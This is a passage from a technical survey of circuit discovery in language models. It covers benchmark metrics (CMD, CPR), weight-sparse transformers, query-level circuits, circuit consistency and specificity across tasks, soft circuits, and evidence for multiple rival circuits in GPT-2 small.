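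These formulas give little weight to small circuits, because sizes between 10 and 100 per cent of the graph make up 90 per cent of the range of k. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 1 per cent of the edges but match the model from 2 per cent onwards. At the benchmark's sizes, its CMD would be only 0.014, which is close to the best results. The 68-edge circuit from ACDC has about 0.2 per cent of the edges, so a good CMD is almost no evidence about circuits of that size.

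Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG generally performed best. Circuits found by patching every edge exactly had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect object task in GPT-2, but a much worse 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, a model with half a billion weights. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the poor result. Exact patching also tests each edge alone, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many edges at once. Circuits made of whole nodes also did badly, because adding a node means adding all its edges.

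They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how often each method ranked a random edge in this circuit above a random edge outside it. The best version of EAP-IG did so 81 per cent of the time, and exact patching did so 28 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. This test measures more directly whether a method finds the right edges, but it covers only one artificial model.

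A 2025 competition added eight methods from three teams. The table shows selected CMD scores from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), all measured on test prompts hidden from the teams.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
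| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, changing the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, changing activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Selection of edges with stable effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Mondorf and colleagues, who entered the average, combined three gradient methods with Edge Pruning and started the mask from one of the gradient estimates. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that an edge could help on some samples of prompts and hurt on others, so they discarded edges whose effects often changed sign. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help and chose the rest by the size of their effects.

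The improvements in CMD on indirect objects are tiny, partly because the older methods were already close to a perfect score. Nikankin and colleagues' result on multiple choice in Llama is much worse than ordinary EAP's, so no method is best everywhere. The new methods improved CPR more. For indirect objects in GPT-2, the average of four methods reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the input version of EAP-IG.

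A method's CPR and CMD scores come from different circuits. The input version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for indirect objects in Gemma 2. If both scores came from one series of circuits, a CPR of 3.20 would imply a CMD of at least about 2.2. The benchmark must therefore use the same edge scores to build different circuits, with helpful edges for CPR and influential edges, whether helpful or harmful, for CMD.

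*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that strongly suppress the answer. The method includes these components early, so its small circuits perform poorly. This objection is fair when the goal is to rank components by importance, but a poor score is appropriate when the goal is a small circuit that behaves like the model, since a circuit with the suppressing components and too few of the helpful ones does not.

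### Training the model to be sparse

All these methods look for small circuits in models that were not trained to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training by setting all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero after every step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

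The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value, or a point where a component reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, a neuron that reads one entry of the stream and writes to another, has three nodes and two edges. As in the first work on image models, the edges are weights, so a researcher can read them directly from the model.

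The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they learned a mask over the nodes and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They set the activation of every node outside the circuit to its average over the training data. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits that performed the tasks equally well in ordinary, dense models with the same skill at predicting code. Ablating the circuits' few nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

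A target stricter than 0.15 would require more edges in the circuit, but the researchers found a similar advantage over dense models when they varied the target.

#### Closing a string in nine edges

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same is true of double quotation marks. The circuit for choosing the right mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

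1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes positive for either kind of opening mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

The two neurons and the head's key and value entries connect to the rest of the network through 41 edges, 9 of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues hope researchers can trace circuits this simple from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

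The circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. A model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, and one would give 0.1. But two among 40 tokens would give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for their explanation because the prediction covered prompts they had not used to find the circuit.

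However, the researchers had simplified the circuit by hand, removing or merging parts that seemed redundant. The six main entries they described had 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out had another 1,217. The automatic search also left some unnecessary nodes in the circuits, so even in a sparse model, it did not reliably find the smallest circuit.

#### What sparse training costs

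If the number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes circuits smaller and the model more capable. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect models trained this way to match the most capable ones.

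In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) later studied one of the models that OpenAI released and found groups of neurons that were consistently active for each of 106 Python concepts. Wilam did not ablate these neurons, so it remains unclear whether the model needs them to process the concepts.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with connections called bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed the entry that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

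## Which inputs a circuit accounts for

ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning select edges by their effect over a dataset of prompts. The result is a task-level circuit, which researchers use to try to account for one ability, such as choosing the indirect object. A query-level circuit is meant to account for the model's answer to one prompt. Attribution graphs also cover a single prompt, but they describe a replacement model.

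Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for query-level circuits in the original model. They write the score of an edge e in a task-level search as

aₑ = (1/|D|) Σ [L(q; e patched) − L(q)],

where D is the dataset, the sum runs over its prompts q, and L is a measure of performance such as the logit difference. For a query-level circuit, D contains only one prompt.

### What averaging hides

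In an invented example, the model's logit difference is 3.5 on each of ten prompts. The table shows how much it drops when a researcher patches one of three edges. A negative drop means that patching the edge increases the logit difference.

| Edge | Each of prompts 1–5 | Each of prompts 6–9 | Prompt 10 | Average drop | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
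| B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A search that ranks edges by their average drop puts A ahead of B, although removing A never changes the answer and removing B changes it on prompt 10. Averaging absolute values instead moves C up the ranking, because its positive and negative effects no longer cancel, but B then comes last. A circuit that leaves out only B has a logit difference of 3.5 on nine prompts and −0.5 on the tenth. Its average is 3.1, or 89 per cent of the model's, so it looks faithful even though it gives the wrong answer on prompt 10.

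Averaging also helps because gradient estimates from one prompt are noisy, and an edge that contributes little can get a high score by chance. Such errors tend to disappear over a thousand prompts. Wu and Barez compared a task-level circuit with circuits built from single prompts on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, allowing 1,000 edges for each. The task-level circuit recovered about 65 per cent of the model's performance over the dataset, while the single-prompt circuits recovered less than half of its performance on their own prompts.

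### Finding a circuit for one prompt

The difficulty was greater with exam questions. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, circuits built with EAP-IG from single astronomy questions needed about 100,000 edges to do better than random circuits. Either the answers depended on about a quarter of the model's edges, or the method was choosing the wrong edges.

Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit built from a paraphrase of a prompt sometimes worked on the original prompt when the prompt's own circuit did not. They turned this into a search method called Best-of-N:

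1. Write up to nine paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Score every edge with EAP-IG, once for the prompt and once for each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the chosen size from each set of scores.
4. Run all the circuits on the original prompt and keep the most faithful one.

For exam questions, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. For sums and products, the researchers reordered the numbers. For indirect objects, they used other prompts from the dataset as paraphrases, although these contained different names.

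The last step requires a reliable score for a single prompt. The usual normalised score takes the model's performance on a contrasting prompt as its zero point. For exam questions, performance is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The contrasting prompt kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The model could still give one option a higher probability than the others, sometimes the right one. This made the usual score erratic, as three marketing questions show.

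| Question | Model | Model on contrasting prompt | Circuit | Usual score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

(The rounded performances give slightly different scores.) On question 2, the model did better without the question than with it. The bounded score, which Wu and Barez call normalised deviation faithfulness, is

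1 − min(|(L(M) − L(C)) / (L(M) − L(M′))|, 1),

where L(M) is the model's performance on the prompt, L(M′) its performance on the contrasting prompt, and L(C) the circuit's performance on the original. If the usual score is f, the bounded score is 1 − |1 − f|, or 0 if that is negative. It penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model, as the benchmark measure CMD does.

The score is capped between 0 and 1, so one odd question cannot dominate an average. But the cap also gives the same score of 0 to the circuit for question 1, which misses the model's performance by only 0.14, and the circuit for question 3, which misses it by 1.09. A low score can therefore mean either that the circuit is poor or that removing the question hardly affected the model.

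Across nine subjects from the MMLU exam benchmark, Best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3 per cent of the model's edges) averaged a bounded score of about 0.6. Circuits built from the prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges to match this. Random circuits scored between 0.1 and 0.2, so 0.6 is a substantial improvement but still well short of the model's behaviour. Best-of-N also outperformed the other methods on school science questions, arithmetic and identifying indirect objects. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, circuits with 5,000 edges averaged 0.4 on astronomy questions.

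Averaging the edge scores over a prompt and its paraphrases worked no better than using the prompt alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may lower the rank of edges that are crucial only for the original wording, as happened to edge B in the example above.

Best-of-N picks the circuit with the best score on a prompt and then reports that same score, so some of the improvement could be luck. But when the best of ten random circuits was chosen for each astronomy question, the score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the good small circuits. Adding random noise to the edge scores instead of using paraphrases also produced some good small circuits, though fewer. This suggests that part of the method's success comes from having several similar circuits to choose from.

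For one indirect object prompt, the researchers compared the task-level circuit with the circuits found for that prompt and for five paraphrases of it, each with 500 edges. All seven circuits shared 66 edges, far more than chance would produce. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the original prompt's, so a search on that prompt alone would have missed them.

In a separate experiment, Wu and Barez tested whether a more faithful query-level circuit is also more useful. They built ten circuits for each of 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured a gender stereotype, then used SAEs to find gender-related features in the most and least faithful circuits. Ablating the features from the most faithful circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the least faithful. This supports using the score to choose between circuits, but the practical effect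 was small, since the bias in probability fell by only 0.063 from an average of 0.542.

### Do prompts from one task share a circuit?

A task-level circuit is a good summary only if the model uses mostly the same parts on every prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested this property, which they call consistency, by finding a circuit for each prompt and counting the nodes that recurred.

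They kept the top 10 per cent of nodes for each prompt. The task circuit then consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. Their measure of consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit, averaged over prompts:

Reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

where Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, S is the task circuit and n is the number of prompts. Suppose four prompts have the circuits {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, B} and {A, D}. A and B each appear in at least half of them, so the task circuit is {A, B}. It covers all of two prompt circuits and half of the other two, for a reuse of 75 per cent. If a node had to appear in every prompt circuit, only A would remain and reuse would fall to 50 per cent.

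The study covered five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, logical expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions, and hard science questions. For each task, the researchers used 1,000 prompts to find the circuits and 200 others to test them. They scored nodes with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), the gradient method from the study of neuron circuits in Llama that holds nonlinear steps fixed. The nodes were either whole components (attention heads and MLPs) or single MLP neurons.

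| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent, but neuron circuits varied so much that almost no neuron appeared in at least 85 per cent of the prompt circuits.

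The size of the components explains some of this difference. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so 10 per cent is 24, and for addition nearly all of those were MLPs. The model has only 26 MLPs, and any two sets of 24 chosen from 26 have at least 22 in common, so high reuse was almost inevitable. The Llama and Qwen circuits contained many more heads, so they provide better evidence.

Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the task circuit instead of a random set of nodes of the same size, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. For example, if accuracy falls from 100 to 80 per cent without the random nodes and to 30 per cent without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. The researchers intended the random set to have the same mix of heads and MLPs as the circuit. This was impossible for addition in Gemma 2 2B because only two MLPs were outside the circuit. Some of the measured necessity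 of component circuits may therefore come from comparing MLPs with heads.

Component circuits for logical expressions recurred from prompt to prompt, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating random nodes, so circuits that recurred were not always necessary.

### Does the circuit belong to only one task?

Li and Subramani also measured specificity, by ablating each task's circuit in turn and testing the model on all six tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average lost when each of the other five is ablated. If accuracy on addition falls 60 points when its own circuit is ablated and an average of 55 points when each of the others is, the gap is 5 points.

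For component circuits from EAP-IG, the average gap was only 0.7 points, so ablating the circuit for science questions, for instance, would typically harm addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit. The gap for neuron circuits was nearly 30 points, but ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects did not affect that task. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated the tests with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

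Component circuits were unspecific largely because they overlapped. On average, the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks shared 56 per cent of their combined nodes. Neuron circuits barely overlapped, except those for easy and hard science questions.

In the base Llama model, all six task circuits shared 17 components (14 MLPs and three attention heads). One head mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. Another attended to the digits in sums and the names in indirect object prompts. These roles are consistent with general-purpose components, but the researchers did not investigate what the 14 MLPs do.

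For each pair of tasks, the researchers ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were absent from the other's. This usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the components, so even the unshared components were generally not specific to one task. Addition was the exception, losing 95 per cent of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25 per cent of theirs.

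A circuit that is not specific to one task can still correctly identify the parts a model needs for that task. Li and Subramani note that a model may generalise better because it reuses the same parts for many tasks. But a circuit of shared parts does not explain what the model does differently for a particular task, such as addition, and ablating it is a poor way to remove one ability because other tasks use the same parts.

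SAE features were also tried as nodes in Gemma 2 2B, in the hope of finding circuits that were both consistent and specific. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons in the same model, and specificity was about the same. The feature circuits were roughly ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, but they did not resolve the conflict between consistency and specificity.

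A task-level circuit can miss features that matter for individual prompts. The feature circuit for indirect objects, for example, consisted of 256 features that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. Ablating them left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each prompt's own top 10 per cent of features made the right name much less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the second ablation removed far more features, between about 1,000 and 3,000 per prompt.

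Component overlap depended more on the scoring method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average component overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. The contrast between components and neurons appeared with both methods, so it is more trustworthy than any particular list of nodes. The study did not cover larger models or multi-step tasks, where the pattern could differ.

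### A number for every edge

Li and Subramani ask whether a circuit should be a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies across inputs. An earlier proposal in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (by Alan Sun) replaces the choice between keeping and removing an edge with a number. A soft circuit assigns to each edge e the value

c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)],

which is the average change in the metric L when e alone is ablated. These are the scores that EAP estimates before a researcher chooses how many edges to keep. Because a soft circuit keeps all of them, it is not a subgraph, and nobody can run it on its own to test its faithfulness.

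Soft circuits are useful for comparing how a model handles different parts of a task. Sun divides a task into subtasks, calculates a soft circuit for each, and uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, to measure how similarly the circuits rank the edges. For example, if four edges score 4, 2, 1 and 0 on one subtask and 8, 3, 0 and 1 on another, only the last two edges swap ranks, and the correlation is 0.8.

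Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average correlation between its subtasks' soft circuits is above ε for every division into subtasks that the researcher considers. These definitions use rank correlation, which weights changes among unimportant edges as heavily as changes among important ones. In a graph with tens of thousands of edges, this could make two circuits look different even when their most important edges agree.

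#### Addition with longer and shorter numbers

Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each. Each of the 64 combinations of lengths was a subtask. With α at 0.6, the soft circuits formed about five groups: sums where the two numbers had equal lengths, where their lengths differed by one, where the first number was longer, where the second number was longer, and where the second number had a single digit.

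The number of circuits the model has for addition depends on α. At α = 0.4, all 64 subtasks belonged to one group, and as α approached 1, each subtask became its own group. The groups at α = 0.6 were not entirely arbitrary, since plotting the soft circuits with a method that does not use α also separated them.

The order of two numbers does not affect their sum, so a model that had fully learned addition could handle a long number plus a short one the same way as a short number plus a long one. Gemma had different soft circuits for the two cases, and its accuracy on them sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. Within a group of problems, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer. Sun fitted curves to this decline almost perfectly, but each curve had three adjustable parameters and at most eight data points, so the close fit is weak evidence that the model was reusing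 one procedure.

#### When a circuit should change

A researcher has to know which differences between inputs ought to matter before treating a circuit's instability as a fault. In logical expressions that contain only "not", added brackets never change the answer. The model phi-1.5 nevertheless had significantly different soft circuits for expressions with and without brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40 per cent when Sun added them. When expressions also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. For example, "not True and False" is false, while "not (True and False)" is true. Phi-1.5 again had different soft circuits for expressions with and without brackets, but its accuracy was much steadier.

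Sun also compared ordinary prompting with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Two models with 8 and 9 billion weights judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Chain-of-thought prompting improved their accuracy and made their soft circuits more stable across five random parts of the dataset. Because random parts require the same skills, this result concerns stability across samples rather than kinds of question. Chain-of-thought answers are also longer, so each edge's score is calculated from more tokens, which might be enough to make the scores more stable.

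These case studies show that stability and accuracy can be related, but not that instability causes errors. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani followed the 1-billion-weight model OLMo 2 through training. Its component circuits were most consistent across prompts within the first 32 billion tokens of a run of about 4 trillion, when the model was still close to guessing on most of the tasks. Consistency therefore did not guarantee ability, although consistency across prompts is a different measure from Sun's stability across subtasks.

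### Claims about prompts outside the dataset

A good score on new prompts from the same dataset is evidence that the circuit works on average for prompts of that kind. It does not show that the circuit works on every such prompt, as edge B illustrates, or on other kinds of prompts. In the indirect object task, for example, GPT-2 small still usually chose the right name when an added sentence repeated that name, but the documented mechanism does not explain how.

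A query-level circuit supports a still narrower claim, about one prompt and the contrast the researcher chose for it. Wu and Barez used contrasting prompts that left out the question, so their circuits concern what the question adds to the options. If the contrasting prompts had only relabelled the options, the circuits would mainly have shown how the model matches an answer to its label. Their method provides some evidence of transfer, because edges chosen on a paraphrase could work on the original prompt. But they kept the best of up to ten circuits, so this is not evidence that a typical circuit still works when the prompt is reworded.

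Finding the same nodes in the circuits for two tasks is also not enough to show that the model uses one algorithm for both. Li and Subramani cite an earlier study of GPT-2 medium, in which 78 per cent of the heads in the indirect object circuit reappeared in the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The earlier researchers interpreted this overlap as a shared algorithm. They may well have been right, but Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions.

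The direct way to extend a claim to a new kind of prompt is to run the same circuit on those prompts, without searching for a new one. If a circuit found on two-digit sums also matches the model on three-digit sums, a researcher can claim that it covers both. If it doesn't match, the circuit's edges are not enough for three-digit sums, but the model may still use all of them together with others.

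## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Researchers usually write about "the" circuit for a task, as if a model had exactly one. Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis, which says that each ability depends on a unique, or nearly unique, part of the model. Few papers state the assumption, but common practice relies on it. For example, a benchmark that scores a circuit search by how much of a known circuit it recovers counts any other circuit as a mistake.

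An OR gate shows that a behaviour can have more than one circuit, because a search can keep either input and drop the other. Two circuits that differ in one edge are hardly competing explanations, so it matters more how different two circuits for the same behaviour can be, and whether the model uses both.

### Listing every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every candidate circuit, avoiding the risk that a search had wrongly returned more than one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

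Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a circuit plus a mapping that translates the neurons' activations into the variables of an algorithm. The mapping must be consistent, meaning that running a step in the network and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then running the step in the algorithm. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent mappings each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

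An invented circuit shows how one set of neurons can have several interpretations. One neuron adds the two input bits, and another outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. The circuit's output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's.

| Input bits | Sum neuron | Both-bits neuron | Output | Sum neuron, if 1 and 2 mean "true" | Sum neuron, if only 1 means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false |
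| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | true | false |

If the sum neuron's values 1 and 2 both mean "true", the neuron detects that at least one bit is 1, and the output excludes the case where both are. If only 1 means "true", the sum neuron already computes XOR, and the output passes on the result. The two interpretations therefore place the XOR computation in different parts of the network.

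An intervention can distinguish these two interpretations. Setting the both-bits neuron to 0 on the input (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2, although this neuron has no role in the second interpretation. But interventions do not always rule out all but one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the trained network that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place.

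The counts depend on how permissive the definitions are. A circuit did not have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be other circuits in the set with unnecessary neurons added. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could show an explanation to be wrong.

### Two sheaves for indirect objects

Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They used a version of DiscoGP, the program that trains a mask to find sheaves (subgraphs that work with everything else set to zero). After finding one sheaf R, they ran the search again with an extra penalty:

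L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R.

E is the set of all edges, lₑ is the number that training adjusts for edge e, and σ converts it into a value between 0 and 1 that is high when the edge is likely to stay. This term penalises each edge that the search reuses from R, while the other terms still favour accuracy and a small number of edges.

For the indirect object task, this gave two sheaves with little in common.

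| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sheaves share 96 of the 2,351 edges in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. On the other tasks, which covered grammatical agreement and variable names in Python, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 per cent. Their accuracy ranged from 91.3 to 100 per cent.

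Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1 per cent as close to what chance would produce. Two sets of this size, drawn at random from the graph's 32,491 edges, would share about

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46

edges, an overlap of 1.9 per cent. The real sheaves share twice as many, even though the search was penalising overlap. The number of shared edges in random draws has a standard deviation of about 6.5, so luck would almost never produce 96. The overlap is very small, but it is not accidental.

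Without the penalty, the overlap is much larger. Two searches that differed only in their random numbers produced sheaves with 897 and 971 edges. The sheaves shared 292 edges, when about 27 would be expected by chance, which is an overlap of 18.5 per cent. The search therefore tends to select certain edges. The 4.1 per cent overlap shows how different two sheaves can be when a researcher deliberately makes them differ, not how much the result normally varies.

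The sheaves differ more in their edges than in their nodes. A and B have a node overlap of 64.2 per cent, but this is weak evidence of a common structure, because each contains about 70 per cent of all nodes and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent.

### Twenty sheaves and a core of three edges

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times for each task. With the penalty, the sheaves for indirect objects averaged 929 edges and 99.6 per cent accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 were in all 20 sheaves. Without the penalty, the sheaves used 6,560 different edges, and 20 were in every sheaf. The researchers conclude that the sheaves do not converge on a common core.

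The number of edges shared by every sheaf can only fall as more sheaves are added, so a small number is not surprising. Twenty random sets of 929 edges would together cover about 14,300 edges and almost certainly have no edge common to all twenty. The 11 shared edges were important, since the model chose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time using only those edges.

A search within these 11 edges found a smaller sheaf. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It is 86.7 per cent accurate.

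This sheaf gives good reason to doubt that a circuit that can perform a task on its own must show how the model performs it. Head 10.7 is one of the heads that Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, which normally attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. In the three-edge sheaf, the head's query and key receive only zeros, so it probably attends equally to every token. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to would lower "John" more. If this is right, the sheaf chooses "Mary" using a head that lowers the logit of "Mary" in the intact model.

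Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the full model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher. The three edges form a single path, which breaks when any one is removed, so the full model does not need this path. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31 per cent, which suggests the edges also matter as parts of other paths.

When the researchers prohibited all three edges, the search could no longer find a sheaf with more than 80 per cent accuracy. It succeeded again when they separated the prompts that name "Mary" first from those that name "John" first. They take this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. However, if the right name always comes first, a sheaf only has to output whichever name comes first, which is easier than finding the name that isn't repeated.

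### Does the intact model use both?

Researchers already knew of redundancy in transformers from the backup heads in the indirect object circuit. Chen and colleagues also cite the hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. When a researcher ablates an important attention head or layer, another component takes over its function.

Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves are different because they are already active when the model runs normally. Their main test cannot establish this, because running sheaf A alone means setting about 96 per cent of the model's edges to zero, a far larger intervention than removing a head. A's success under these conditions does not show that A does the task when the rest of the model is running.

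The accuracy of the model without each sheaf is also evidence against two independent routes. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with most of the rest of the model, yet accuracy falls to 46.2 per cent. If B were a complete second route, accuracy should stay high. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential to both sheaves, or B works only when the other edges are switched off.

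A trained mask can also combine edges into a route that the intact model never uses, as may have happened with the three-edge sheaf. Given these objections, the experiments are stronger evidence that many subgraphs are sufficient for the behaviour than that the model uses many mechanisms, though the objections do not show that the sheaves are artefacts.

### A counting argument for rival circuits

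Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect rival circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output on a given prompt, so the effect of a circuit is the sum of the effects of its edges. Suppose a circuit has s edges, none of which changes the score by more than B in either direction. Its total effect on a prompt then lies between −sB and sB. If we divide this range into steps of size δ and consider D prompts with one score each, there are at most

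(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

possible results, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must have the same result, and their effects differ by no more than δ on any prompt.

For example, 20 edges can form 15,504 different circuits of 5 edges. With B = 1 and δ = 0.5, there are 21 possible results per prompt and 9,261 possible combinations for three prompts. This is fewer than the number of circuits, so at least two circuits must have the same results on all three prompts. With a fourth prompt there are 194,481 combinations, which is more than the number of circuits, so a match is no longer guaranteed.

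The same thing happens in a real model. The proof treats the output of each head or MLP as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each prompt has at least two possible results, so 156 prompts have at least 2¹⁵⁶ possible combinations of results, and the argument cannot guarantee that two circuits match on that many prompts or more. It also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, because their agreement with the full model is one of the theorem's assumptions. The theory makes rival circuits plausible, but the evidence for them in language models comes from the experiments.

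### Different edges, same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by changing the inputs while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model should then predict the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands, based on how common each word was in the training data, or from all four bands together. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

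In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 per cent of their edges on average, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. In the smallest model, the figures were 79.5 and 76.3 per cent. This small difference was statistically reliable in every model, so someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

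The researchers tested this by starting from the edges that appeared in all five conditions and adding those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, the added edges helped almost equally across conditions, raising accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on words from their own condition and by 73.3 points on words from the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by about 1 point. Only about 1 per cent of the edges specific to one condition recurred in all three runs.

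Circuits from the same band were interchangeable too. When the researchers tested a circuit on the words used to find another circuit from its band, its average accuracy was between 0.990 and 1.017 times its normal level, depending on the model. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges were in all three circuits from a band.

The circuits were only partly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

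Such a negative result is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the original tests found differences in both structure and function.

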